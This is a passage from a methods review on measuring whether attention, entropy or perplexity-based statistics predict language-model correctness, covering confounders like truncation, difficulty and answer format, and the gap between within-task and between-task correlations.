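The order of the options can affect accuracy. When Nguyen and Salim moved "Yes" from the first to the second position, Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy rose from 41% to 59% on true claims and from 25% to 36% on false ones. The move also changes the option's distance from the end of the prompt, where researchers often measure attention. Shuffling the options for each question keeps a preference for one letter from being mistaken for a relation between attention and knowledge. Option order did not explain the study's main result, since all ten models did better on true claims than on false ones wherever "Yes" appeared.

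### Truncated answers

Truncation strengthens any relation between length and errors, because truncated responses are among the longest and normally count as wrong. It may have affected some of the HeadEntropy results. A cluster of responses at exactly the token limit is a clear sign of truncation. Su and colleagues used a limit of about 8,000 tokens, and wrong answers on MATH averaged more than 6,000, so many of them probably reached the limit.

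*Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (Cochran, 2026) reports a less obvious way that truncation can distort a statistic. The study reproduces earlier work by Zhao, and Cochran publicly registered the analysis plan before the main runs. The statistic is calculated from the model's answers instead of its attention. At successive points in a chain of reasoning, the model generates five short continuations, and the entropy of their final answers measures its uncertainty.

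The sequence of these entropies could have up to nine points. Cochran found that the ninth point mostly indicated truncation, although a longer sequence had appeared to mean longer reasoning. When a chain had already stated its answer, the model usually had nothing to add, so the last set of continuations was empty and the ninth point was missing. A truncated chain still left the model something to complete. In a detailed rerun of 100 mathematics problems, 52% of truncated chains reached nine points, compared with 3% of complete ones.

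The number of points is a poor measure of length, because adjusting for it also partly adjusts for truncation. Cochran adjusted for it in a secondary check on whether a steady fall in entropy predicts correctness. The partial correlation was between 0.11 and 0.27 in six of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, and close to zero in the other two.

Truncation can also be common without explaining a result. Cochran found that the total drop in entropy correlated with correctness at 0.41 for Qwen2.5-7B on 500 mathematics problems, but the 600-token limit had cut off 36% of the chains. Truncation could have produced this correlation, because a truncated chain hasn't settled on an answer, so its entropy has dropped little and it is usually wrong. Cochran repeated the run with a limit of 1,280 tokens, which reduced truncation to 3.2%. The correlation did not fall, and its 95% confidence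 interval was 0.42 to 0.57.

Raising the output token limit is better than discarding truncated responses, because discarding them removes mostly hard questions and changes the sample. If a rerun would take too much compute, researchers can report results with and without the truncated responses.

Cochran also attributes a reasoning-trained model's low accuracy on GSM8K (34%) to the 600-token limit, but in a sample of 50 problems, only 18% of the model's reasoning chains were truncated. Even if all of the truncated chains had reached the correct answer, accuracy would have been only about 52%. A separate 150-token limit on continuations may explain some of the remaining shortfall.

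A related problem arises when the statistic and the grade come from the same samples. Cochran used the same five final continuations to compute the final entropy and to choose the majority answer for grading. If the continuations agree, entropy is low and the graded answer has broad support, so the entropy and the grade are linked by construction. When Cochran graded the answer in the original chain instead, the AUROC of the final entropy on 100 problems fell from 0.77 to 0.70.

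### Difficulty and the identity of the benchmark

A hard question can make attention more diffuse, lengthen the answer and raise the chance of an error. Unlike length, difficulty has to be estimated. People or other models can rate it, but a question that people find hard may be easy for a model that saw it in training.

In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to answer questions from 38 tasks and then rate, for example, how much effort each question had taken. These self-ratings largely kept their ability to predict errors after the researchers controlled for external difficulty ratings. In a separate analysis, they also predicted errors after the researchers controlled for prompt and response length.

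Difficulty can also be inferred from results. Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, did this for 5,230 problems from 17 benchmarks that test agents, which are models combined with software that lets them act. They assumed that the probability of success depends on the difference between an agent's ability $\theta_a$ and a problem's difficulty $\beta_t$:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma(\theta_a-\beta_t)$$

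They estimated both from the results of 497 agents. An estimate used as a control should leave out the answer being predicted, because otherwise the control contains part of the outcome.

Krsteski and Meyer wanted to predict these difficulties without running the agents, and their data show how misleading a benchmark's identity can be. Predictions based only on each benchmark's average difficulty and the agents' estimated abilities distinguished successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.81, although these averages can't show which of two problems in the same benchmark is harder. Giving every problem the same difficulty still produced an AUROC of 0.72, only because some agents are better than others.

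An attention statistic that is high on every question of an easy benchmark and low on every question of a hard one will predict correctness in the pooled data, even if it can't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones within either benchmark. To correct for this, Krsteski and Meyer standardised difficulty within each benchmark by subtracting the benchmark's average and dividing by its standard deviation.

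They then predicted the standardised difficulties in two ways. In ordinary cross-validation, the training data included other problems from the same benchmarks. In the leave-one-benchmark-out test, they trained on 16 benchmarks and tested on the remaining one, repeating this for each benchmark. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and estimated difficulty.

| Information used | Benchmarks seen in training | New benchmark |
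|---|---|---|
| Length of the problem's description | 0.086 | 0.101 |
| Next-token entropy | 0.193 | 0.137 |
| All features | 0.399 | 0.225 |

The entropy comes from a small model that reads another model's attempt to reason through the problem. Like token entropy in the earlier tests, it doesn't involve attention. When the predictor used all features, the correlation fell by almost half on a new benchmark. Some of what it had learned was therefore specific to its training benchmarks, even though the difficulties were standardised. Length predicted little in either test, so it can't stand in for difficulty here.

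### A regression with several controls

Logistic regression can include several confounders at once. For item $i$ from task $k$, let

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{correct}_i)}{1-P(\text{correct}_i)} = \alpha_k+\beta s_i+\gamma\ln n_i+\delta p_i$$

Here $s_i$ is the attention statistic, measured in within-task standard deviations, $n_i$ is the prompt's length, and $p_i$ is the position of either the evidence or the token where the researcher measures attention. The left-hand side is the log odds of a correct answer. Each task has its own intercept $\alpha_k$, which allows average accuracy to differ between tasks and accounts for anything constant within a task, including the answer format and chance rate. As a result, $\beta$ depends only on comparisons within tasks.

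The coefficient $\beta$ is the change in the log-odds of a correct answer when the statistic rises by one standard deviation and length and position stay the same. If $\beta$ is 0.4, the odds increase by a factor of $e^{0.4}$, or 1.49. This would raise a 50% chance of being correct to 60%, and a 90% chance to 93%. Under the normal-distribution assumptions used earlier, a $\beta$ of 0.4 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.61 within a task.

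The model has a single $\beta$ for all tasks, so opposite relations on two benchmarks could cancel out. A separate slope for each task would reveal this. Length and position may also need curves instead of straight lines. In the answers Su and colleagues sampled, for example, accuracy often peaked at a moderate length.

On multiple-choice questions, the standard formula wrongly allows the probability of a correct answer to approach zero. A model that guesses among $m$ options is still right $1/m$ of the time, so the following version is more accurate:

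$$P(\text{correct}_i) = \frac{1}{m}+\left(1-\frac{1}{m}\right)\sigma(\eta_i)$$

where $\eta_i$ is the right-hand side of the regression above.

### When a control removes too much

Suppose difficulty explains three quarters of the variation in attention and causes errors only by making attention diffuse. If attention correlates with correctness at 0.40, controlling for difficulty would still reduce the correlation to 0.21, because the comparison is then between equally hard questions, whose attention differs much less.

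In this example, a perfect measure of attention would keep its regression coefficient but have a wider confidence interval. Real attention statistics are noisy, so their coefficients would also shrink. This is because difficulty would partly indicate how diffuse the attention really was, so the regression would attribute some of attention's effect to difficulty.

Controlling for a variable that the model's behaviour affects can also hide a real relation. Diffuse attention might make a model lose track of a problem, write a longer answer and reach the token limit. Controlling for answer length would then remove this effect of attention on errors. In Nguyen and Salim's study, controlling for whether the response fact-checked the claim could hide a relation in the same way if attention to the claim leads to fact-checking. Prompt length and option order don't raise this problem because they are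 fixed before the model processes the text.

But leaving out answer length would let difficulty inflate the statistic's apparent value. Liu, Yan and colleagues offer some evidence on whether length itself causes errors. They took reasoning texts on GSM8K that began with "Okay" or "Alright", kept the first 200 tokens, and changed only the opening word to "To". With the smallest model, the rest of the reasoning shrank from 1,461 to 419 tokens, but accuracy fell only from 88.6% to 86.3%. If length caused many errors, a cut this large should have raised accuracy. Much of the relation between length and errors on such problems therefore probably reflects difficulty, which is a reason to control for length. Reporting $\beta$ with and without answer length shows how much the estimate depends on doing so.

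The right control also depends on the purpose. A statistic that only detects hard questions can still be useful for flagging doubtful answers, provided it does more than measure length. But a study of whether attention explains errors has to separate the effect of attention from that of difficulty.

### Repeated answers to one question

The strictest way to control for difficulty is to compare several answers that the same model gives to the same question. The prompt, format and evidence are then identical, and nobody has to estimate how hard the question is.

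Suppose a model answers two questions five times each, and gets the easy one right four times and the hard one right once. A statistic is 0.8 for every answer to the easy question and 0.4 for every answer to the hard one. Its AUROC over all ten answers is 0.80, counting ties as half, but among answers to the same question it is 0.50 because the statistic differs only between the questions. A user could use it to decide which questions to check, but not to choose the best of the model's five answers to a question.

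D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, show how much difference this control can make. They studied moments when a model abandons one approach for another, often with a phrase such as "Wait, let's re-evaluate". These shifts are a feature of the written reasoning and don't involve attention weights. They collected 320,000 responses to 500 math problems, sampling at 20 stages of training and four levels of randomness.

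Responses with a shift were right 18.4 percentage points less often than the others. The difference fell to 8.3 points in a logistic regression that controlled for the level of randomness and gave each problem its own intercept. It shrank by more than half mainly because shifts were more common on hard problems.

On crossword clues, responses with a shift were correct 10.5 points more often, but after adjustment the difference was 3.3 points and not significant. Another table in the paper gives a raw difference of −6.2 points for what appear to be the same responses, so the crossword result is unreliable.

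The crossword data contain 83,200 responses to only 130 clues. Responses to the same clue resemble one another, so treating them as independent would greatly understate the uncertainty. D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro used clustered standard errors to account for this resemblance. Tests of any attention statistic on repeated answers need the same precaution.

Giving each question its own intercept also biases the coefficient $\beta$ when there are few answers per question. With two answers per question, ordinary logistic regression with these intercepts estimates $\beta$ at about twice its true value. Conditional logistic regression avoids this bias by comparing right answers only with wrong answers to the same question. Questions that the model always or never answers correctly contribute nothing, so the result applies only to questions of intermediate difficulty.

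Length had a strong negative correlation with accuracy across questions, but when Su and colleagues compared answers to the same question, the shortest were usually not the most accurate. They sorted each question's ten answers from shortest to longest and computed the accuracy at each rank. Across the four combinations of model and benchmark, accuracy peaked at the shortest answer once, at the second shortest twice and at the fourth shortest once.

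Repeated answers to the same question can't test attention statistics computed on the prompt. Prompt tokens can't attend to the answer, so their attention weights are the same whatever the model later writes. Such a statistic has one value for all ten answers, so it can't separate the correct answers from the incorrect ones, and its AUROC among them is exactly 0.5. It can still predict how likely the model is to answer the question correctly.

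## Comparing averages across tasks and models

To compare tasks, researchers average the statistic over the questions in each task and plot each average against the model's accuracy on that task. If a model answers 1,000 questions from each of ten benchmarks, its 10,000 answers are reduced to ten points for calculating the correlation between tasks.

The points can also be different models on one task, or training checkpoints of one model. These plots measure different relationships, and their correlations can even have opposite signs. In the invented example below, each cell gives a model's average statistic on a task, followed by its accuracy there.

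| Model | Task A | Task B | Task C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.2, 70% | 0.4, 50% | 0.6, 30% |
| Medium | 0.3, 80% | 0.5, 60% | 0.7, 40% |
| Large | 0.4, 90% | 0.6, 70% | 0.8, 50% |

On every task, the large model has both a higher statistic and higher accuracy than the small one, so the correlation between the two across models is 1. Across tasks the correlation is −1, because each model's statistic is higher on harder tasks. Using the correlation across models to judge task difficulty would therefore make the hardest task look like the easiest.

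Comparisons between tasks also have to account for guessing. An accuracy of 50% is no better than chance on questions with two options, but well above the 25% chance rate on questions with four. A simple correction subtracts the chance rate from the accuracy and divides the result by 100% minus the chance rate, which gives 0 for two options and 0.33 for four.

The studies below use the probabilities that models assign to tokens rather than attention weights, and in most of them each data point is a model. They therefore show what token weighting can achieve with averages, but they don't test whether average attention is related to accuracy.

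### LongPPL

If a model gives the $n$ tokens of a text probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, its perplexity (how badly it predicts the text) is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i\right)$$

A model that gives every token a probability of 0.5 has a perplexity of 2. Another model that gives nine tokens a probability of 0.65 and the tenth 0.05 has a perplexity of 1.99, so the two models look equally good. But if the tenth token is a name that appeared 20,000 tokens earlier, only the first model has used the distant text, and the perplexities on that token are 2 for the first model and 20 for the second.

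Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, base their score, LongPPL, on such tokens. A separate evaluator model reads each text twice, once with the full context and once with only about the last 4,096 tokens before each prediction. A token counts as key if it meets two conditions:

$$\ln p_{\text{full}} - \ln p_{\text{short}} > 2 \quad\text{and}\quad \ln p_{\text{full}} > -2$$

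The first condition requires the full context to make the token at least 7.4 times as probable. The second requires a probability above 0.135 with the full context, which excludes tokens that remain hard to predict. LongPPL is the tested model's perplexity on the key tokens only. "Key" here refers to tokens that the model predicts, not to earlier tokens that it attends to.

On LongEval, a retrieval test in which the answer tokens are known, the first condition alone separated answer tokens from others with 85.6% accuracy, and both together with 98.2%. The researchers then computed LongPPL on 50 government reports and correlated it with models' scores on three long-text benchmarks. Lower perplexity is better, so a useful measure should correlate negatively with benchmark scores.

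| Score | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | −0.11 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| LongPPL, graded weights | −0.43 | −0.21 | −0.17 |
| LongPPL, key tokens only | −0.96 | −0.86 | −0.84 |

Each point behind the −0.96 correlation is a model with a single LongPPL value, computed on the same reports for every model. LongPPL can therefore help rank models, but it can't show which of the three benchmarks is hardest for any of them.

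The graded version does worse probably because it keeps the ordinary tokens. It weights each token by how many times more probable the full context makes it, up to a limit. With a limit of 5, the value Fang and colleagues use in training, key tokens that make up 10% of a text would have at most 36% of the total weight.

The correlations stayed strong when the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B replaced Qwen2-72B as the evaluator, at −0.96, −0.89 and −0.90. They were somewhat more sensitive to the thresholds, and lowering the first from 2 to 1 weakened the RULER correlation to −0.69. LongPPL stopped distinguishing between models when each served as its own evaluator, perhaps because a model that struggles to use distant text selects only the few tokens on which it succeeds.

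When fine-tuning Llama-2-7B, Fang and colleagues also gave more weight to tokens that distant text helps the model predict. After 100 training steps on books, accuracy on LongEval was 46%, compared with 24% for ordinary training, but the LongBench score rose only from 26.6 to 27.2. These tokens therefore seem to matter most for retrieving facts from a long text.

Later work supports a narrower use of LongPPL than the −0.96 correlation might suggest. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) cites three groups that found no relation between ordinary perplexity and the understanding of long texts, and credits LongPPL with helping to restore that relation. But *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) tested LongPPL on short reasoning texts, comparing ways of writing out the reasoning instead of models. LongPPL's rank correlations were 0.60 and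 0.62, compared with 0.82 for ordinary perplexity. LongPPL corrects for distant context, and short texts have little of it, so this result limits where LongPPL applies but doesn't contradict the original finding.

LongPPL is also unstable when a text has few key tokens. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) skips texts with fewer than ten key tokens because their LongPPL is occasionally extremely large. If four key tokens have a probability of 0.5 and a fifth has 0.0001, LongPPL is 11. With 49 key tokens at 0.5 and one at 0.0001, it is 2.4.

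### Learning the weights from benchmark results

Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Salience Vector*, fit the token weights directly to benchmark results. For a fixed set of texts, they give model $m$ a score

$$C_m = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i w_i \ln p_m(x_i)$$

where $p_m(x_i)$ is the probability that the model assigns to token $x_i$, $w_i$ is the token's weight and $N$ is the number of characters. An S-shaped curve turns the score into a predicted accuracy:

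$$A_m = \gamma + \frac{1-\gamma}{1+e^{-\alpha(C_m-\beta)}}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the accuracy expected from guessing. With four options, a model whose score equals $\beta$ has a predicted accuracy of 62.5%, halfway between 25% and 100%.

The weights come from a small language model with an added linear layer that gives each token a number. Training alternates between two steps. The researchers first keep the weights fixed and choose $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to match the known accuracies of a set of models. Then they keep the curve fixed and adjust the linear layer. Each benchmark gets its own weights, but all use the same 550 text examples, most of them drawn from the benchmarks.

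Ge and colleagues used more than 50 open models, fitting the weights on smaller ones and testing them on larger ones. The table gives the root mean squared error on the test models, in percentage points of accuracy. The last column uses only the probability of the correct answers.

| Benchmark | Learned weights | Equal weights | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 3.8 | 15.5 | 18.2 |
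| BBH (reasoning) | 4.8 | 24.1 | 28.8 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 7.9 | 27.3 | 31.4 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 6.7 | 5.6 | 18.2 |
| C-Eval (Chinese) | 6.1 | 16.3 | 18.9 |
| CMMLU (Chinese) | 5.8 | 16.4 | 19.2 |

Learned weights reduce the error by more than half on every benchmark except HellaSwag, where equal weights do slightly better. The predictions are for models left out of the fit, but the training set includes smaller models from each of their families. For example, Llama-3-70B was in the test set and Llama-3-8B was in the training set. Leaving out whole families would be a harder test, and extrapolating from a family's smaller members would be a useful baseline. On MMLU, the typical error was 0.5 points for the training models and 3.8 for the test models, so a low error on the training models is weak evidence of accuracy on new ones.

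In a second test, Ge and colleagues used checkpoints of two models, which they had trained on different mixtures of data, as the data points. They included early checkpoints of both models in the fit and predicted the later accuracy of one, with a typical error between 2.5 and 6.4 points. A developer could use such predictions to follow a training run without repeatedly grading thousands of answers, if the weights for the benchmark already exist.

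### Benchmark signatures

The weights can also come from a search through ordinary text. Wu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks through Perplexity in the Wild*, measured how well 32 models predict 16.9 million tokens from web pages, books, code and other sources. For each of 89 benchmarks, they kept the 1% of tokens whose perplexity had the most positive relation to the models' scores and the 1% with the most negative. They then added tokens to a linear regression one at a time, as long as each improved the fit by more than a penalty for complexity. The selected tokens, typically about 30, are the benchmark's signature.

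Such a large search over so few models would find strong correlations even in random numbers. Among 16.9 million independent, normally distributed measurements unrelated to a benchmark's scores, the strongest correlation with those scores would typically be about 0.80, positive or negative. Perplexities of different tokens are far from independent, but even 100,000 independent measurements would typically produce a correlation of 0.70. The regression, with 30 tokens and a constant, has 31 adjustable numbers to fit 32 scores, so it could fit almost any set of scores closely.

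On four benchmarks, the regressions have an adjusted R² (the share of variance explained, corrected for the number of predictors) of 0.45 to 0.93. This correction doesn't account for the search that selected the tokens. Wu and colleagues report that the method held up when they left out one model at a time. That test is fair only if they repeated the search each time without the omitted model.

A study of how much benchmarks overlap found that models' scores on MMLU's history questions agree more closely with their scores on its chemistry questions than with their scores on a history benchmark from outside MMLU. Benchmarks with the same question format also tend to agree. In comparisons between tasks, fifty subjects from one collection therefore provide much less evidence than fifty unrelated tasks.

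### Predicting where reasoning helps

*Token Signature* (Liu, Xu and Li, 2025) compares tasks directly, but it predicts the benefit of chain-of-thought prompting rather than accuracy. This kind of prompting asks a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Liu, Xu and Li give a model only the question and record the probabilities of the first 50 tokens of its response. They then compute the rank correlation between probability and position, which is positive if the probabilities tend to rise and negative if they tend to fall.

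The "instance" indicator computes this correlation for each response and averages the results over the benchmark. The "aggregated" indicator first averages the probabilities at each position, then computes one correlation. Averaging first removes much of the fluctuation in individual responses, so a weak trend shared across responses becomes visible. For Llama-3.2-3B on an easy set of science questions, the instance indicator was −0.06 and the aggregated indicator was −0.61.

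A positive indicator predicts that reasoning will significantly raise accuracy, and a negative one predicts that it won't. Across 14 sets of questions and four models, the aggregated indicator was right in 50 of 56 cases (89%) and the instance indicator in 39 (70%). Always predicting no benefit would have been right in 35 cases. Predicting a benefit only on mathematical and symbolic tasks, which requires no measurement, would have been right in 45, five fewer than the aggregated indicator. Some of that difference may come from the choice of 50 tokens, which Liu and colleagues selected from five lengths because it worked best on these same cases.

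A small classifier, trained on 50 questions from each benchmark, chose between reasoning and a direct answer for each question. Its choices gave an average accuracy of 63.7% across all models and benchmarks, compared with 63.0% for always reasoning and 53.9% for always answering directly. Using whichever mode was better overall for each model and benchmark would have given 64.2%, so choosing question by question had no visible advantage over choosing once for each model and benchmark.

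For Llama-3.2-3B, the average response length on 10 of the 14 sets almost exactly matches that of one mode, which also suggests that the classifier chose the same mode for nearly every question in each of those sets. The classifier still cut token use by 39% compared with reasoning on every question, but mostly by recognising which benchmark a question came from.

### Intervals for a handful of points

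The usual 95% confidence interval for a correlation comes from a transformation by the statistician Ronald Fisher:

$$z = \tfrac12\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad z \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

where $n$ is the number of points. Converting the two limits back gives the interval for $r$.

| Tasks | Interval for r = 0.9 | Interval for r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.09 to 0.99 | −0.68 to 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.62 to 0.98 | −0.19 to 0.86 |
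| 20 | 0.76 to 0.96 | 0.07 to 0.77 |
| 50 | 0.83 to 0.94 | 0.26 to 0.68 |

With five tasks, the confidence interval for a correlation of 0.9 runs from almost no relation to a nearly perfect one. The formula for this interval assumes that the data points are independent and roughly normally distributed. Related benchmarks, or several models from one family, are not independent, so the true interval is wider.

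### Leaving tasks out

A single unusual task can produce most of a correlation, so researchers should recompute it with each task left out in turn, and with related tasks left out together. Liu and colleagues' published values show why. The table gives the correlation between their aggregated indicator and the gain from reasoning, first over all 14 sets of questions and then without the two arithmetic sets, GSM8K and MultiArith. The last column gives the indicator's correlation with the accuracy of direct answers over all 14 sets.

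| Model | Gain, all sets | Gain, no arithmetic | Direct-answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.68 | 0.44 | −0.86 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.82 | −0.33 | −0.81 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.76 | 0.30 | −0.71 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.62 | 0.51 | −0.64 |

For Mistral-7B, the correlation between the indicator and the accuracy gain from reasoning is 0.82, but it becomes slightly negative without the two arithmetic sets. Reasoning raised accuracy by 41 and 63 points on those two sets and by less than 5 points on every other set. The high correlation therefore comes from the indicator separating arithmetic from the other tasks.

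The relation to direct-answer accuracy is more robust. Excluding arithmetic tasks, the correlation still lies between −0.54 and −0.80, so models tend to do worse without reasoning on tasks where their confidence rises over the first 50 tokens. However, this result comes only from a reanalysis of data collected for another purpose, and the four models share the same 14 sets, so they aren't four independent confirmations. Answer format may also contribute, since a model that begins with an option letter will have a different pattern of probabilities from one that begins with a calculation.

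A stricter check is to fit a line to the other tasks, use it to predict accuracy on the omitted task, and compare the error with that of guessing the other tasks' average accuracy. If the line does no better, the correlation has not been shown to help predict accuracy on a new task. As in cross-validation over questions, the researcher has to choose the heads, layers and formula again for each omitted task.

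### Choosing among many statistics

Searching for the best statistic is more likely to turn up a chance correlation when comparing tasks than when comparing single questions, because there are so few tasks. The table shows the strongest correlation, positive or negative, that would typically appear among independent statistics unrelated to accuracy. The last column assumes 448 statistics, one for each attention head in Qwen3-1.7B.

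| Tasks | Best of 20 useless statistics | Best of 448 useless statistics |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| 20 | 0.48 | 0.66 |

A permutation test can account for this search. The researcher shuffles the accuracies among the tasks, which breaks any real link with the statistics, then recomputes every candidate's correlation and records the strongest. The researcher repeats this several thousand times. If 3% of the shuffles produce a correlation at least as strong as the strongest one in the unshuffled data, the p-value is 0.03. Testing only the statistic with the strongest correlation would ignore the search and make the result look far more significant than it is.

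With very few tasks, even a perfect rank correlation may not be statistically significant. Four tasks have only 24 possible orders, and two of them give a perfect correlation, one positive and one negative, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/24, or about 0.08. Shuffling also treats the tasks as interchangeable, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is if several tasks come from one collection.

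### The ceiling set by noisy scores

A benchmark score is an estimate, and its random error weakens any correlation with it. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the true averages, without measurement error. If the errors are independent, the expected correlation in the data is roughly

$$r \approx \rho\sqrt{R_s R_a}$$

$R_s$ and $R_a$ are the reliabilities of the statistic and the accuracy, meaning the share of each one's observed variance that reflects real differences. Even a perfect statistic ($\rho = R_s = 1$) has an expected correlation with observed accuracy of only $\sqrt{R_a}$, which researchers call the noise ceiling.

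When a benchmark has $N$ questions and the true accuracy is $p$, sampling the questions adds a variance of $p(1-p)/N$ to the measured accuracy. At 50% accuracy, the standard error is 7.1 percentage points for 50 questions and 1.6 for 1,000. The table gives the resulting ceiling for data points whose true accuracies are all near 50%, with a standard deviation of 5, 10 or 20 percentage points.

| Questions per point | Spread of 5 | Spread of 10 | Spread of 20 |
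|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| 200 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Noise thus matters most when the models or tasks are similar. In Fang and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, every LongEval score is an even percentage, which would happen if the test had 50 questions. If their models were also compared on 50 questions, sampling error could explain part of the gap between LongPPL's correlation of −0.86 with LongEval scores and its correlation of −0.96 with LongBench scores.

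An observed correlation can exceed the ceiling by chance when there are few points. It can also exceed the ceiling when the statistic and the accuracy come from the same questions, because a sample with unusually many easy questions may shift both averages together. Computing the statistic on one half of each task's questions and accuracy on the other half removes this shared error. The two halves can also be used to estimate reliability. If accuracies on them correlate at 0.80 across tasks, the reliability of the full benchmark is about 0.89 and the ceiling is 0.94.

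## How weak relations within tasks and strong ones across tasks fit together

A statistic can correlate with correctness at 0.05 within tasks and at 0.9 across them without contradiction. The first correlation compares questions from the same task, while the second compares task averages, and neither determines the other.

The sociologist W. S. Robinson made this point in 1950, in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, using the 1930 United States census. Across individuals, being born abroad correlated weakly with being illiterate, at about 0.12. Across states, the share of foreign-born residents correlated with the share of illiterate residents at about −0.5. Immigrants were somewhat more likely to be illiterate, but they tended to settle in states where other people were more literate.

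Grouping can also strengthen a correlation without changing its sign. In the same census, the correlation between being Black and being illiterate was 0.20 across individuals, 0.77 across the 48 states and 0.95 across nine larger regions. Social scientists call the mistake of drawing conclusions about individuals from correlations between groups the "ecological fallacy". Concluding from a between-task correlation of 0.9 that the statistic can pick out individual wrong answers is the same mistake.

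### Splitting the pooled correlation

Each item's value is the sum of its task's average and the item's deviation from that average. This splits the pooled correlation, over all items of all tasks, into two parts:

$$r_{\text{pooled}} = r_{\text{between}}\,\eta_x\,\eta_y + r_{\text{within}}\sqrt{1-\eta_x^2}\,\sqrt{1-\eta_y^2}$$

Here $\eta_x^2$ is the share of the statistic's variance that lies between tasks, and $\eta_y^2$ is the same share for correctness. The within-task correlation uses every item's deviation from its task average, and the between-task correlation weights each task by its number of items. With these definitions, the formula is exact.

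The share $\eta_y^2$ is usually small because grades are either 0 or 1, so they vary a lot within any task that is neither very easy nor very hard. If average accuracy is 60%, the total variance of the grades is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Task accuracies with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points contribute 0.0225 of that, or 9%. A statistic that perfectly tracked task accuracy but had the same value for every item in a task would have a pooled correlation of only 0.31 with the grades.

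The two parts can also have opposite signs. Suppose a statistic correlates with correctness at 0.10 in every task, but tasks with higher averages on the statistic have lower accuracy, with a between-task correlation of −0.9. If 20% of the statistic's variance and 9% of the variance in correctness lie between tasks, the pooled correlation is −0.04. Someone who looked only at the pooled data would take higher values as a sign of wrong answers, although within every task they are associated with correct ones. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a relation that holds in every group reverses in the combined data.

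### Two constructed examples

Both examples use invented numbers. In the first, the statistic has a standard deviation of 1 within tasks, and its task averages have a standard deviation of 0.5. Average accuracy is 60%, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points between tasks. The within-task correlation is 0.05 and the between-task correlation is 0.9.

Task averages account for 0.25 of the statistic's total variance of 1.25, so $\eta_x$ is 0.447. For correctness, $\eta_y$ is 0.306. The formula gives

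$$0.9 \times 0.447 \times 0.306 + 0.05 \times 0.894 \times 0.952 = 0.123 + 0.043 \approx 0.17$$

About three quarters of the pooled correlation comes from differences between tasks. Reporting only the pooled value of 0.17 would make the statistic look more than three times as informative about individual answers as it is.

The slopes show more clearly what is happening. A slope is the change in the chance of a correct answer when the statistic rises by one unit. To get it, one multiplies the correlation by the standard deviation of correctness and divides by that of the statistic:

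$$b_{\text{within}} = 0.05 \times \frac{0.466}{1} = 0.023 \qquad b_{\text{between}} = 0.9 \times \frac{0.15}{0.5} = 0.27$$

One extra unit is associated with 2.3 percentage points more accuracy within a task and 27 points more between tasks, about twelve times as much.

Averaging alone can't explain this example. It removes random variation between items, so it can turn a weak correlation into a strong one, but it doesn't make the slope steeper. If the within-task slope also held between tasks, a task with an average 0.5 units higher would be only 1.2 points more accurate, and the between-task correlation would be 0.08 instead of 0.9.

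In the second example, the slope is 0.023 both within and between tasks. The statistic again has a standard deviation of 1 within tasks, but its task averages now have a standard deviation of 5, and the task accuracies have a standard deviation of 13 percentage points.

| | Unequal slopes | Equal slopes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation within tasks | 1 | 1 |
| Standard deviation of task averages | 0.5 | 5 |
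| Within-task correlation | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Between-task correlation | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Pooled correlation | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Slope within tasks | 0.023 | 0.023 |
| Slope between tasks | 0.27 | 0.023 |

Both columns have the same within-task and between-task correlations, but for different reasons. With equal slopes, the within-task correlation is weak only because the items in a task have similar values. If the items in each task varied three times as much, it would rise to about 0.15. With unequal slopes, something that differs between tasks must explain most of the relation across tasks.

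Researchers should therefore compare slopes as well as correlations. Slopes can only be compared if the statistic has the same units in every task. Dividing it by each task's own standard deviation is convenient for estimating a within-task effect, but makes this comparison impossible.

Equal slopes remove the need for a separate explanation of the between-task relation, but they don't prove that the statistic affects correctness. Long questions might both raise entropy and cause errors, within tasks and between them, which could produce equal slopes without any direct link between entropy and correctness.

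### Telling the explanations apart

Several things can produce a weak relation within tasks and a strong one across them, and more than one may be at work.

| Explanation | Check |
|---|---|
| A property of whole tasks affects both averages | Compare only tasks that share the property |
| The statistic varies little within tasks | Compare the two slopes, then add more varied items |
| The statistic is noisy for single items | Measure it twice per item and correlate the results |
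| There are too few tasks | Compute the interval for the between-task slope and leave out each task in turn |
| The relation has opposite signs in different tasks | Estimate a separate slope for each task |

Answer format alone could produce the example with unequal slopes. Suppose accuracy is 75% on half the tasks, which have yes-or-no questions, and 45% on the other half, which need written answers. If the statistic averages one unit higher on the yes-or-no tasks, perhaps only because their prompts look different, the between-task correlation is 1 and the slope is 0.30, even though there is no relation among tasks with the same format.

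Noise is a less plausible explanation for such a large difference. Random error in the statistic multiplies the within-task slope by the statistic's reliability, the share of its within-task variance that isn't error. The error barely affects the between-task slope because it averages out over each task's many items. Error alone would reduce a slope of 0.27 to 0.023 only if the reliability were about 0.09.

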